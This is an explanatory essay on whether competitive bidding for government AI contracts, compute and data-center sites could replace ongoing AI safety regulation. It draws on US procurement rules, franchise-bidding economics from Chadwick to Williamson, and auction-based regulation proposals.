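# Can competitive bidding for government AI contracts substitute for ongoing safety regulation?

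## What is being compared: competitive awards and continuing regulation

Governments award contracts for AI services, time on publicly funded computers and access to public land for data centers. Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, want these awards. When more firms want an award than can have it, the public body can make them compete on safety commitments as well as price. Safety commitments are promises about testing, safeguards, security, reporting or limits on use.

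The argument for letting that competition replace a safety regulator is that a developer knows better than officials which safeguards it can build and what they cost, and a rival's bid gives it a reason to offer safeguards it would otherwise hold back. The public body needs no new law because it is only choosing whom to deal with, and firms that dislike the terms can stay out. Once the winner signs, its promise becomes a contractual duty. The economist Harold Demsetz argued along these lines about public utilities in 1968. In what economists call franchise bidding, a public body grants an exclusive or privileged right to supply a service for a fixed period to whichever firm offers the best terms, and competition before the award replaces regulation after it.

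People have similar hopes for AI purchasing today. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends contract language as a low-friction tool that can improve governance without new AI legislation. Bloomberg Government's commentary *California AI Order's Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* praises a California executive order on AI purchasing as faster than legislation and harder to reverse than policy. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) points out that the Pentagon is the federal government's biggest technology buyer, so its conditions for winning a contract can become de facto rules beyond military systems. The Federation, at least, does not propose replacing regulation with procurement. It calls procurement the "first line of defense", which leaves room for other safeguards.

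### Three kinds of award

In a supply contract, the government is the customer. It pays for access to a model, or for a product with a model inside it, and can set conditions on what it buys. The government does not always get AI through competition. The Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, found in *Agencies Should Collect and Apply Lessons Learned to Improve Future Procurements* (2026) that some agencies awarded new contracts to get AI, while in other cases vendors introduced it. An agency whose existing software gains an AI feature may never have compared different developers' safety promises.

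When the government allocates computing power, it is the supplier. A public body that pays for a large computer invites applications and gives the winners a share of its running time. It can then set conditions on the work developers do on the machine, including training models, whereas a buyer of finished services sees that work only from outside. How much a developer will promise depends on how much it needs the machine, and a company with its own data centers may need it very little.

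Land and power awards have longer timelines. In November 2025 the US Department of Energy asked for offers to build on its Paducah site in Kentucky. By July 2026 it had chosen Brookfield to develop and operate a data center campus there and NextEra Energy to build and own the power supply, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026). The plan is for 1.8 gigawatts of computing, more than $100 billion of private money and completion in 2031. Brookfield is an investment company and NextEra is a power company, so a promise about how a model behaves would have to come from whichever AI firm later uses the computers, and that firm may have had no part in the bidding.

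### From solicitation to renewal

US federal procurement has the most complete written rules for competitive awards. The main rulebook is the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), which the government is rewriting. OMB (2026), the White House budget office, announced the first of three packages of proposed rules in June, but agencies had already started using the new text in 2025 through temporary deviations from the old one.

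A competition starts when an agency issues a request for proposals. Under Part 15 of the *FAR Overhaul* text, the request must describe what the agency needs, the contract terms it expects to use, and every factor that will affect the choice, with the relative importance of each. Price and quality are nearly always factors, and past performance normally is. The agency must also state whether all the factors other than price, taken together, matter significantly more than price, about as much, or significantly less.

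The agency also chooses how to select the winner. In a tradeoff, it may pay more for a better proposal. Under "lowest price technically acceptable," it sets minimum requirements and takes the cheapest offer that meets them. It can also decide beforehand to take the highest-rated proposal with a fair and reasonable price. This choice matters a great deal for safety, because a developer gains nothing under the lowest-price method by promising more than the minimum. Civilian agencies must avoid that method where possible when they are mainly buying information technology or cybersecurity services.

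Firms then submit proposals and officials rate them. *Subpart 15.3* of the codified FAR, the version that the overhaul is to replace, permits ratings by color, adjective, number or rank. The agency need not disclose its rating method, but it may judge proposals only on the factors it announced, so a safety promise that falls under none of them does not help the bidder. The agency can award the contract without negotiating if it said in advance that it might. Otherwise it narrows the field to the most highly rated firms, negotiates with each, and invites final revisions. The official who chooses the winner must document the reasons but does not have to quantify the tradeoffs.

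The signed contract omits some of what decided the competition. Under the overhauled text, contracting officers leave the instructions to bidders and the evaluation factors out of the contract and keep them in the file. A promise that earned a good rating therefore binds the winner only if it is written into the contract's own terms, such as the description of the work or the special requirements. The work often lasts for years. When the term ends, the agency renews the contract or holds a new competition, and the prospect of losing that competition is the main competitive pressure on the firm after it signs.

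Agencies award some federal contracts without competition. They must generally use full and open competition, but Congress lets them limit it where competition is infeasible or conflicts with other government goals, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Noncompetitive Federal Contract Awards*.

### Floors and discriminators

A safety condition can enter a competition in two ways, which *'Voluntary' Until the Government Is Your Customer* (Tillipman, 2026) describes using procurement lawyers' terms, "floor" and "discriminator". A floor is a condition that every bidder must meet to be eligible. A discriminator is an optional feature that earns a bidder a better rating. If an agency buying a chatbot rejects every developer that refuses outside testing, testing is a floor. If it considers all developers but rates the tested ones higher, testing is a discriminator.

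The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, set minimum requirements for AI contracts in October 2026. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that a new clause lets the government run automated assessments of a language model for safety, bias and truthfulness, and suspend its use at any time. A contractor has seven calendar days to report a material change that weakens the model's guardrails. It must also report a material violation of the clause within 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. The clause covers only AI that the government itself is buying, so it generally excludes a contractor's internal tools.

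Every bidder must meet a floor, so it protects the agency whoever wins, but it gives no bidder a reason to exceed it. A discriminator does give that reason, for as long as the agency is willing to pay for the extra performance. Under *Subpart 15.3* of the codified FAR, if a request for proposals promised credit for exceeding mandatory minimums, officials may negotiate for still better performance, but they may also suggest that a bidder remove the excess and lower its price. An agency short of money could therefore negotiate away the safety margin that the competition had produced.

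Discriminators can also become requirements over time. Tillipman's example is a 2026 executive order that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before release to other trusted partners. Although the order disclaims any licensing regime, an agency could rate participating developers higher when it buys AI, and later make participation a condition of bidding. Congress could impose the same condition by statute, or the White House through procurement policy. FedRAMP, the federal program that authorizes cloud services, went through a similar progression from guidance to a de facto requirement for selling cloud services to agencies, and then to law. Tillipman also expects pressure on firms that never sell to the government directly, because prime contractors pass their obligations down to the companies whose models they use. This is the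 best reason to think purchasing could have effects beyond its formal scope. The cloud precedent concerns security for government customers, though, so it is weaker evidence of what firms would do for other customers.

### Standard contracts and other transaction agreements

All of this applies to standard contracts under the FAR. US agencies can also use other transaction agreements, which are made outside the standard procurement rules with largely negotiated terms. Congress first allowed these in 1989 for defense research and later extended them to prototypes and production. GAO's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2025) reports that the Defense Department committed more than $18 billion through prototype and production agreements in fiscal year 2024, roughly ten times the $1.8 billion it had committed eight years earlier.

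The default clauses in a standard contract let the government end it unilaterally, which the contractor generally cannot do. They also usually require the contractor to keep working during a dispute and seek money later. An other transaction agreement starts from what GAO calls a "blank sheet of paper". Some let the contractor withdraw without the government's consent, and officials told GAO that they often get less insight into a contractor's costs under these agreements. The law that governs ordinary contract disputes does not apply either, as Tillipman (2026) notes in *Military AI Policy by Contract*, so the parties have only the remedies they wrote in. Negotiators can improve safety by adding a testing duty that no standard clause contains, or weaken it by leaving out protections that a standard contract includes by default.

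The form also changes how much competition there is. If a firm wins a competitive prototype agreement and completes the prototype successfully, the department may give it the production work without further competition. Firms then compete on safety promises only once, at the prototype stage, when officials know least about how the system will behave in wide use. Defense officials seem to recognize the risk of the looser form. Of 18 weapon programs that GAO examined, 10 had moved or planned to move to standard contracts for production, and officials cited the stronger protections among their reasons. GAO did not choose the 18 to represent the whole department, and its findings did not concern AI models as such.

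### What oversight does after the award

Continuing oversight means supervision after the award by a body that can inspect, change requirements and impose penalties. A contract can provide some of this. The GSA clause gives the government the right to test and the power to suspend, and it imposes a duty of notice. A contractor that falsely certifies compliance may also face liability under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding the government. Continuing oversight differs in that it applies even if no one negotiated for it.

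A buyer can inspect what it buys, but a regulator can inspect every firm its law covers, including those that lost the competition or never entered it. When knowledge of a danger changes, a regulator can issue a new rule for the whole industry, whereas a contracting agency has to work through its agreements one at a time. The agency can direct some changes in standard contracts, but the Federation of American Scientists found state AI contracts that run for a decade or more, which is a long time to rely on a safety promise about AI.

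Penalties also differ. A buyer can suspend the contract, withhold payment or leave. The GSA clause caps a contractor's liability for decommissioning costs after termination for cause at 25% of the affected order, and the developer can keep selling the same model to everyone else. Tillipman raises a harder problem, which is that some safety commitments limit what the customer may do with the model, as in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons. The government is then both bound by these limits and the first to interpret them. Even a vendor that has negotiated a right to withdraw would normally use it only after the use it objects to has happened, and in national security work the government may not let the vendor remove the technology.

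A contract binds only those who sign it. A person harmed by a model has no part in the negotiation and usually no way to make the agency act, whereas a regulator can take complaints from anyone and hold public hearings on its rules. Cable television, the classic test of franchise bidding, mostly avoided this problem. Towns made cable companies compete chiefly to hold down the price for subscribers, and if a company broke its promise, the subscribers who paid more saw it on their monthly bills and could complain to the town. An AI developer's failure may instead harm a hospital that attackers break into with the model's help, in a country whose government never bought the model.

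### Replace, reduce or add

Arguments about purchasing and safety tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence. One is that bidding replaces oversight. This would be true only if the promises that won a contract stayed adequate and enforceable for its whole term, with only the contracting agency monitoring them, and covered the serious risks, including those that arise outside government use. Evidence that firms promise a lot when bidding does not establish this.

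A weaker claim is that bidding reduces how much oversight is needed. A regulator would still exist but could do less, perhaps because bidders had already handed over test results or because the buying agency caught failures early. Evidence for this would be a case where the regulator did less work and safety did not decline. The most cautious claim is that bidding only adds to oversight. Government would get better-behaved AI for its own use, but the regulator would have as much to do as before. If a developer reliably sent its seven-day notices under the GSA clause, that would be good evidence for this last claim, but it would support replacement only if the notices also led someone to protect people who had never used the government's system.

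## The theory that competition for a contract can replace a regulator

The idea that bidding could replace a regulator comes from a debate about the prices of services such as water, gas and cable television, which economists often treat as natural monopolies. In a natural monopoly, one firm can serve the whole market more cheaply than two or more firms could, usually because most of the cost is fixed. A cable company has to run wires down every street before it earns anything, but connecting one more house then costs little. MIT's *Franchise Bidding and CATV*, a set of lecture slides, shows average cost falling from $14 to $8 when the share of homes subscribing rises from 40% to 80%. A second company would have to lay its own wires and share the same customers.

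The drawback is that a single supplier has no rival to undercut it, so it can charge well above its costs, and some households that would have paid the cost of the service go without. The usual remedy is for the government to keep other firms out and control the price itself. *Regulation and Administered Contracts Revisited* (Crocker and Masten, 1996) sets out this remedy before describing the challenge to it. To control the price, the regulator has to find out what the service costs, largely from the company that benefits if the answer is high, and has to ask again whenever costs change.

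### Competition for the field

Edwin Chadwick, an English lawyer and sanitary reformer, proposed a different remedy in 1859. He distinguished competition "within the field", where firms serve the same customers, from competition "for the field", where firms compete for an exclusive contract from a public body to serve the whole market for a set period. He criticized the first kind, using London's water supply as his example. *Chadwick and Demsetz on Competition and Regulation* (Crain and Ekelund, 1976) recounts that seven companies divided the city. Six had started as competitors, with two or three sets of pipes under many of the same streets, and Chadwick estimated that nearly three-fifths of the water was wasted. Paris, by contrast, had merged its gas companies under a single contract. Chadwick reported that costs there fell by 30% for private customers and 40% for public customers, while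 the gas improved and the value of the shareholders' property rose by 24%. He was campaigning for the idea, and London and Paris differed in more than their contracts, so these figures are illustrations at best.

Chadwick applied the idea beyond natural monopolies. London had between 600 and 700 undertakers for about 120 funerals a day, yet he thought they charged monopoly prices because grieving families had no time to shop around. Paris put the entire funeral trade out to contract, with nine classes of service at set prices. This broader version fits AI better than the cable version does, because several companies sell frontier models but most customers cannot judge how safe a model is.

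He was the earliest advocate of competition for the field, but his plan relied on officials of "high administrative intelligence and integrity" to design the competitions, study the cost of service and "enforce the rigid performance of the contracts". For omnibuses he called this body a "Council of Surveillance". Crain and Ekelund read this as a proposal for a new kind of regulator. They conclude that the council would have done nearly everything a modern US regulatory commission does except set the rates, and they doubt that an industry would have found it any harder to capture.

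In "Why Regulate Utilities?" (1968), Harold Demsetz argued that competition for a franchise could replace regulation of its price. Falling average costs explain why a town should have one cable company, but not why that company would charge a monopoly price. If many firms could bid for the franchise, one that asked for a monopoly price would lose to a lower bid. The argument assumes that there are many potential bidders and that collusion among them is too costly to work. Demsetz also set aside long-lived equipment and uncertainty about the future to isolate the effect of competition.

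The economist Lester Telser objected that even perfect bidding only pushes the price down to average cost. That is still more than the cost of serving one extra customer, so too few people would buy. Demsetz replied in 1971 that a well-designed contract could solve this, and that any remaining inefficiency would come from "the difficulty of devising suitable contracts" and not from a lack of competition. This concession moved the argument from the auction to the contract, and Oliver Williamson and Victor Goldberg criticized his reliance on contracts a few years later.

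Richard Posner, then a young law professor, turned the theory into a policy. In a 1969 essay, summarized in the Cato Institute's *Posner on monopolies* (1999), he had argued that people exaggerated the harms of natural monopoly, and that regulation was expensive and might not control those harms. He was more tentative in *Cable Television* (1970), a study for the research organization RAND. He set out several ways for a city to handle a cable franchise, including requiring reasonable fees, capping profits and requiring a suitable range of services, and he urged a period of experimentation because nobody yet knew what cable would become.

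Two years later he recommended that cities auction franchises to the company promising the lowest rates. He also suggested having applicants sign up subscribers before the award and giving the franchise to whoever secured the largest commitments. Households, rather than officials, would then choose between a cheap basic service and a better, more expensive one. The weakness is that households would be judging a service that did not exist yet.

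Posner himself had doubts about this theory. Crocker and Masten quote his admission that a contractual solution "could turn out to be quite costly", and that whether it would was "an unstudied empirical question". Posner (1972) also kept a role for regulators, concluding that only limited regulation of cable was justified and proposing a federal statute to divide that work among federal, state and municipal authorities.

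### How bidding sets a price

Suppose three companies could serve a town for $10, $12 and $15 a month per subscriber, including a normal return on their investment. Without a rival or regulator, the $10 company would charge $20. The town holds an open auction, lowering the price from $20, and each company stays in as long as it is willing to serve at that price. The $15 company leaves when the price drops below $15, and the auction ends when the $12 company leaves just below $12. The town signs with the $10 company at about $12. Subscribers pay about $8 less a month than a monopolist would have charged, and no official needed to know any company's costs.

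A sealed auction can produce the same result. *Competition for the Market*, a reference page on utility regulation from the Regulation Body of Knowledge, describes a version in which the lowest bidder wins but receives the second-lowest price. The $10 company gains nothing by bidding $11, because its bid does not affect what it will be paid. So it bids $10, the next company bids $12, and the price is again $12.

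The winner keeps $2 a month more than it needed, because the auction stops at the runner-up's cost rather than the winner's. A fourth company able to serve for $10.50 would bring the price down to $10.50. *Awarding Monopoly Franchises* (1987) reaches a similar result in a formal model, where the winner's expected profit falls as the number of bidders rises. Collusion raises the price. If the $12 company agrees to sit out, the price rises to $15. If the $15 company also sits out, the price returns to $20, the same as without an auction.

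The result also depends on what the companies bid. Suppose the town sold the franchise to the highest bidder. At a price of $20, the $10 company would make $10 a month on each subscriber and the $12 company would make $8, so the bidding would end at about $8 per subscriber. The same company would win, but the town would collect most of the monopoly profit, and subscribers would still pay $20 unless the town gave the money back to them. Chile avoids this with its highways. According to the magazine Regulation (2002), it usually awards a project to the firm that bids the lowest toll, although this format alone is unlikely to solve the problems of road concessions.

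A lowest-price rule can reward poor service. Say a company can save $3 a month per subscriber by taking a week to answer repair calls instead of a day. The $12 company could then bid $9 and beat the $10 company, unless the $10 company also slowed its repairs. According to MIT's slides, a winner whose contract is based on price may skimp on quality, so the government will have to set quality standards and enforce them. A town that does so is already doing part of a regulator's job.

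### Adding safety to the bid

A scoring auction tries to deal with quality inside the competition. The buyer announces a formula in advance, and the bid with the highest score wins. In its simplest form, applied to safety, the formula is:

score = V(s) − p

Here s is the level of safety the bidder promises, V(s) is the dollar value the buyer places on that level, and p is the price.

An agency buying a year's access to an AI model might measure safety as the share of a fixed set of attacks that the model's safeguards block, and value each percentage point at $500,000. Developer A promises to block 90% for $40 million. The agency values that promise at $45 million, which is $5 million more than A's price. Developer B promises 98% for $43 million. The agency values that promise at $49 million, which is $6 million more than B's price, so B wins despite charging $3 million more than A.

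If the agency values each point at only $300,000, A's score becomes 27 − 40 = −13 and B's becomes 29.4 − 43 = −13.6. A now wins with a less safe model, although the bids are the same. The winner changes at $375,000 a point, which is B's extra $3 million in price divided by its eight extra points.

The formula also affects what developers offer. If blocking one more percentage point costs a developer $300,000 and adds $500,000 to the value of its bid, it can add the point and raise its price by $400,000, which increases both its score and its profit by $100,000. It will keep adding points until the next one costs $500,000. The number of rivals does not affect this calculation, so the level of safety depends chiefly on how much the buyer has said it will pay for it. More competition mostly lowers the price, although a bigger field is also more likely to include a developer that can build good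 safeguards cheaply.

US federal tradeoff procurements apply this principle more loosely, without the formula. With or without a formula, bidding on safety can replace a regulator only if the buyer has several things that the buyer in a lowest-price cable auction could partly take for granted.

The theory requires enough bidders who act independently. If only one developer applies, it wins whatever it offers, unless the agency also sets a minimum score. If several apply but have agreed not to offer outside testing, their scores all fall by about the same amount and their ranking doesn't change. Regulation Body of Knowledge notes that having many bidders, or very different ones, makes collusion less likely. Frontier AI has few developers, and their businesses are fairly similar.

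The promise also has to be measurable. An agency can check a promised 98% blocking rate by running the attacks, and could show the results to a court, so the promise is what economists call verifiable. A promise to take reasonable steps against misuse is easy to make, and officials can't score it in the formula. Chadwick praised Paris for hospital heating and ventilation contracts under which officials judged only the outcome and left the means to the contractor, and he produced figures showing lower charges and fewer deaths. Hospital deaths are common enough to count, but the worst AI failures would be rare, perhaps unprecedented. An agency would have to score a stand-in such as test performance, and a developer can sometimes improve its test results without making the model much safer. Using several stand-ins makes the problem worse. MIT's slides warn that when bids have many dimensions,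 companies may choose the mix that most interests officials over the one that does the public most good.

Finally, the buyer has to value safety as much as the public does. The agency's $500,000 a point reflects the harm it expects to avoid itself. Suppose each point is worth another $400,000 to people who have no dealings with the agency. The winning developer will stop adding safeguards when the next point costs $500,000, though the public would benefit from further safeguards costing up to $900,000 a point. Extra bidders would not close that gap. The agency would have to pay to protect those other people from its own budget, or someone with authority over the whole industry would have to step in.

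### An auction run by an AI regulator

Bornstein, Che and colleagues (2024) apply auction theory to AI safety in *Auction-Based Regulation for Artificial Intelligence*. In their proposal, the regulator runs the auction, and developers must enter a model before releasing it. The regulator announces a minimum level of compliance, which could cover safety, fairness or a weighted mix of measures. Developers spend money to make their models compliant and then submit them. The regulator tests each model and bars any that falls short. It pairs the remaining models at random and gives the developer of the more compliant model in each pair a premium, such as a tax credit or faster approval of its models. The other developer may still release its model.

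Economists call this an all-pay auction because losers as well as winners pay their bids. Here the bid is the money a developer spends on compliance, which it cannot recover whatever the regulator decides. In a scoring auction for a government contract, by contrast, a bidder can promise safeguards and build them only if it wins. The all-pay regulator judges a finished model, so its approval does not rely on a promise the developer could later break.

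Bornstein and colleagues show that, with a minimum standard and no premium, no developer exceeds the minimum. A developer spends exactly enough to reach it if releasing the model is worth more than that cost, and otherwise does not release the model.

With the premium, a developer that enters should spend:

b = p + v·F(v) − ∫₀ᵛ F(z) dz

In this formula, p is the cost of just reaching the minimum, v is the value this developer places on the premium, and F(v) is the share of developers who value it at less than v. Suppose every developer follows the same rule, and those who value the premium more spend more. A developer then beats its randomly chosen rival whenever it values the premium more highly, which happens with probability F(v). It raises its spending until a slightly better chance of the premium is no longer worth the extra cost. A developer that places no value on the premium spends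 p, and adding up the small increases from there gives the formula. Any developer that values the premium at all therefore spends more than p.

In an invented example, values are scaled so that the most any developer could gain is 1, the minimum costs 0.25 to reach, and the value of the premium is spread evenly across developers from 0 to 0.5. One developer values release at 0.22 and the premium at 0.2. Under the plain minimum, it would spend 0.25 to gain 0.22, so it stays out. In the auction, it has a 40% chance of winning the premium, which is worth 0.08 on average. Under the formula, it spends half of that, 0.04, on going beyond the minimum, for a total of 0.29. Its expected gain is 0.22 + 0.08 − 0.29 = 0.01, so it enters with a model that is safer than the rule requires.

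Bornstein and colleagues report that their auction raises spending on compliance by up to 20% and participation by up to 15% compared with the plain minimum. They calculated these gains from two assumed distributions of how much developers value release and the premium, one flat and one bell-shaped. In 100,000 simulated trials, a developer did worse when it strayed from the predicted bid and its rival did not. The simulations confirm the mathematics but give little evidence of how actual AI companies would behave.

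The comparison also mixes two effects, because the plain minimum comes with no premium. Some of the extra participation comes from the regulator offering more money. A subsidy for every model that passed would also attract entrants, but it would not persuade anyone to exceed the minimum, so that part of the result comes from competition.

The model assumes that more compliance always costs more. To test this, the researchers trained image classifiers to identify gender from photographs of faces, and raised the less-represented racial group's share of the training images from 5% to 50%. A measure of unequal error rates between groups fell from 22.55 to 9.38. This supports the assumption for one kind of fairness, where the cost comes from collecting data. It is weak evidence for safeguards against misuse, because a developer may spend heavily on a method that does not work.

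The design depends on the regulator's ability to measure compliance. The main result assumes that the regulator and the developers test on data from the same distribution, so that a developer knows in advance roughly how its model will score. Compliance must also be measurable on a single scale. An appendix relaxes this requirement slightly by showing that broad grades, such as low, medium and high passes, are enough if the regulator can rank the models. Bornstein and colleagues cite the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit whose expert panel scores AI companies on safety, as evidence that such grading is feasible. But those scores are based partly on companies' plans and procedures, which experts can grade without knowing whether a particular model is safe.

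Another appendix considers repeated auctions, which would suit an industry that keeps updating its models. A developer could resubmit an improved model and compete for the premium again, but it would earn the value of first release only once. A developer might also enter a half-trained model early, since it loses nothing by failing to win the premium. The appendix suggests that the regulator could limit how often each developer may enter. The regulator would therefore have to set the minimum, test every model, pay the premiums, decide how often to hold auctions and keep failing models off the market. The auction improves on an ordinary rule by giving developers a reason to exceed the minimum, but it leaves the regulator with more to do. A purchasing agency could test models and pay premiums, but it could not keep failing models off the market.

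## Why incomplete contracts weaken what a bidder promised

Demsetz based his argument on an easy case, a state that buys automobile license plates every year from the lowest bidder, and he called long-lived equipment and uncertainty "irrelevant complications". The economist Oliver Williamson argued in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976), and at greater length in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985), that these complications were the main issue. A state can see at once whether a license plate is right, and the factory that stamps it can make something else next year. A cable network stays in the ground for decades, serves one town, and may have to carry services that nobody had thought of when the company signed the contract.

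A complete contract would list every event that could affect the service and specify what the company must do and may charge in each case. Nobody can write one for a complicated service, so real contracts are incomplete and leave some situations uncovered. Demsetz accepted this and expected the parties to renegotiate when something unforeseen happened, with penalty clauses to keep them honest. Williamson replied that renegotiation goes smoothly only if both sides know how each option would affect profits and can prove it cheaply to an arbitrator. Otherwise each side has a reason to present the figures in its own favor.

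Contracts for AI safety are incomplete. A developer can promise that its safeguards will block a fixed set of attacks, but people keep inventing new attacks and the developer keeps changing the model. Williamson divided the resulting problems into three stages: the award, performance under the contract, and renewal.

### The award

"Lowest price" means little until the buyer has defined what it is buying. Posner wanted households to make that choice by subscribing with applicants before the award. Williamson pointed out that this adds up people's preferences in an arbitrary way. If one applicant offers an expensive, high-quality service and wins 30% of the money pledged, while four applicants with similar cheap services split the other 70% equally, the expensive service wins even though most of the money went to cheap ones. An agency that scores the bids itself avoids this problem, but it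 has to guess how much each kind of quality will matter over the life of the contract.

Officials may also be unable to tell which promise is believable. In Williamson's example, three companies promise a town the same standard of reliability. One plans to install durable equipment, another to keep backup equipment ready, and the third to hire more maintenance staff. Perhaps only one of these plans will work, and the town finds out which after it has signed the contract. AI developers could likewise promise the same blocking rate but plan to achieve it differently, by training the model to refuse, filtering its output, or having staff review suspicious accounts.

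Uncertainty also favors risk-taking bidders. Williamson warned of "adventurous" bids from the companies most willing or best placed to take political risks. A company that expects to renegotiate can make a buy-in bid, an unrealistically good offer that it doesn't expect to have to keep. A careful company that prices in everything it has promised will look expensive by comparison. An OECD paper lists Williamson and Goldberg among the researchers who doubt that competitive bidding suits complex projects. They stress that buyer and supplier need to exchange information to write a good specification, which is hard to do at arm's length.

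### Performance under the contract

Once the company has started work, the public body will rarely want to remove it. A long contract is meant to persuade the company to invest in equipment that takes years to pay off, and few companies would invest if they could lose the franchise over a small failure. Removing the company also means lawsuits and a disrupted service. For officials, replacing the winner would amount to admitting that they chose badly, and Williamson quotes the political scientist Harry Eckstein's remark that public decision-makers "develop a justificatory rather than a critical attitude" toward their own decisions. They therefore usually look for a compromise.

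The company can meet the written terms of the contract while ignoring their purpose. *Revenue Based Auctions and Unbundling Infrastructure Franchises* summarizes Williamson as predicting that a franchise holder will skimp on maintenance if nobody can observe the condition of the equipment. Technical standards alone do not solve this, because someone has to test the system, interpret the results and decide what the company must fix. Individual subscribers lack the data and skill to do that, so it makes sense for a specialized office to do it for all of them.

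Setting prices is similarly difficult. A price fixed for years stops matching costs. The parties can tie it to a price index, but an index tracks local conditions and new technology badly. The town can instead agree to cover the company's actual costs, but then the company has little reason to save money and the town has to audit its accounts. These are the standard complaints about regulated utilities, and Demsetz had offered bidding as a way to escape them.

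The winner can also use its accounts to bargain. If officials don't want it to fail, it may get better terms by threatening bankruptcy. Williamson inferred that skill at negotiating with officials becomes valuable in itself, and that a company with low costs but poor political skills may never win a contract.

### Renewal

Posner's answer to most of these problems was to keep contracts short. Williamson agreed that short contracts have advantages. The parties don't have to foresee everything, because they can deal with each event at the next renewal, and a company that must soon bid again has a reason to cooperate. But this works only if rivals can compete with the current holder on roughly equal terms when the contract runs out.

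The holder would already own a network while a newcomer would have to build one, so Posner proposed that the newcomer could insist on buying the old network at its original cost less depreciation. Williamson listed what could go wrong. The holder may have bought equipment at inflated prices from a company it owns or a supplier that paid it a kickback, or recorded ordinary labor as construction. Depreciation is a matter of judgment, especially for technology that becomes obsolete. And because the newcomer may buy at that price but doesn't have to, it will probably first offer what the equipment would fetch in some other use, which is very little for buried cable. The two companies then haggle over a wide range of prices, perhaps in court.

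Workers' knowledge is harder to transfer to a new contractor than physical assets such as cable. Experienced workers know the faults of particular machines, have found shortcuts, and are used to working together. They also have informal understandings with their employer about promotion and job security, which they would have to renegotiate with a new one. So the contract holder can usually employ their skills at lower cost than a rival can. After the award, competition among many bidders becomes a negotiation between two parties who depend on each other, a change Williamson called a "fundamental transformation."

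A defender of bidding can reply that companies foresee this advantage and compete it away at the start by bidding below cost to win later profits. Williamson doubted this defense, partly because subscribers would pay too little at first and too much later, which would distort how much of the service they use. The winning bidder would also be gambling that the town will not change the terms before the company recovers its losses.

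Williamson thought franchise bidding could work where physical assets are easy to move or sell, as in trucking, local air services and perhaps postal delivery. The government could own the terminals and let a new winner bring its own vehicles. *Competitive Bidding for a Long-term Electricity Distribution Contract* describes how London Underground invited bids for a thirty-year contract to operate, maintain and renew its electricity network. The problems Williamson had found in the cable franchise of Oakland, California, did not arise. This one case shows that bidding can succeed even with long-lived, immobile equipment, but not how often it does.

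AI supply contracts are closer to trucking than to cable in one respect. A developer that loses a government contract can use the same models and computers to serve other customers, and its successor doesn't need to buy them. This is a good reason to expect more competition at renewal than cable companies faced. But switching is harder for an agency that has rebuilt its software and working habits around one developer's model than it is for the developer.

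### Hold-up in both directions

A relationship-specific investment is spending that loses much of its value if two parties stop dealing with each other. Crocker and Masten describe four forms. A company may buy equipment designed for one customer, build next to that customer, train staff in skills only that customer needs, or add so much capacity for one large buyer that it could not sell the output elsewhere. Any of these allows hold-up, in which one side uses the other's dependence to extract better terms after the deal is made.

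Suppose an agency pays a developer $14 million a year and a rival would charge the same. Before signing, the agency could reject any higher price. It then connects the model to its databases, trains its staff and completes a security review. Switching to the rival would now mean repeating $5 million of work. At the next annual renewal, the developer can ask for almost $19 million, and the agency is better off agreeing. The developer could also keep the price at $14 million and ask to drop a testing duty, which would be harder for outsiders to notice.

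The government can do the same to the developer. Suppose the developer spends $6 million on a version of its monitoring tools that works only on this agency's secure network, and serving the agency then costs $10 million a year. The developer needs $16 million to break even in the first year. Once the tools are built, the agency can offer $11 million, and the developer will accept because that recovers $1 million of its investment, while refusing would recover nothing. A developer that expects this will want payment in advance or a long contract. Without either, it won't build the tools, and the agency loses a safeguard that both sides would have wanted.

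Businesses seem to plan for hold-up. Crocker and Masten review a study by the economist Paul Joskow of 277 contracts between coal mines and electric utilities in force in 1979. The contracts ran longer where the investments were more specific to the relationship. They also review a comparison of telecommunications in several countries by Brian Levy and Pablo Spiller, who found that private companies kept investing only where the law restrained regulators and the restraint was enforced. Regulation may therefore not solve the problem, because an unrestrained regulator can hold up a company too.

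### Why a long contract needs an administrator

Long contracts protect investment, but more unforeseen things happen in fifteen years than in two. The economist Victor Goldberg (1976) called long-term relationships of this kind "administered contracts". Because the parties can't settle the terms in advance, they agree on a procedure for changing them, which Goldberg compared to a constitution. The procedure sets out who may propose a change, what information the company must hand over and who settles disputes. Someone then has to receive the proposals, check the information and make the decisions.

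That person does much of what a utility regulator does. Goldberg concluded that economists had overstated the case against regulation, because many of its problems come from the service itself and would arise under any arrangement for supplying it. Even rules that keep competitors out, which economists usually treat as a favor to the industry, may make sense if they protect an investment that customers need.

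Williamson described regulation as a very incomplete kind of contract. The company accepts changes without bargaining over each one, and in exchange it gets a fair overall return. This weakens its incentive to control costs, so the exchange is worth making only when conditions change enough to make repeated bargaining expensive.

American cities seem to have learned this by experience. Crocker and Masten recount the legal scholar George Priest's history of the franchises that cities granted for gas, water, electricity and streetcars in the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Most ran for 20 to 30 years. When companies performed badly, cities wrote more detailed contracts. When that failed, they wrote looser ones and left the details to council subcommittees or boards of arbitrators. Mahoney, in *Evolution of the Regulatory Contract*, stresses Priest's observation that utilities and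 their regulators constantly adjusted terms within a long-term framework. The later state utility commissions were therefore less of a break with the past than they might appear.

None of this proves that regulation works well. Williamson thought regulators tend to expand their powers into neighboring matters, often with bad results, and resist being abolished. SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions, uses his 1976 article to illustrate what he called "remediableness", the principle that a flaw in one institution is a reason to replace it only if an available alternative would do significantly better. Bidding does not meet that standard if the town has to recreate most of the regulator's work to run the contract.

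Williamson and Goldberg compared a town with a commission that served the same subscribers, but an AI regulator would cover far more people than a purchasing agency does.

### Who decides what the contract leaves open

Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart (1986) and Hart and John Moore (1990) turned part of this argument into formal theory. They asked who decides when something happens that the contract doesn't cover, and answered that the owner of the asset involved does. Ownership brings residual control rights, the right to decide every use of the asset that the contract has not settled. Each side knows this before anything goes wrong, so ownership affects how much each is willing to invest in the relationship.

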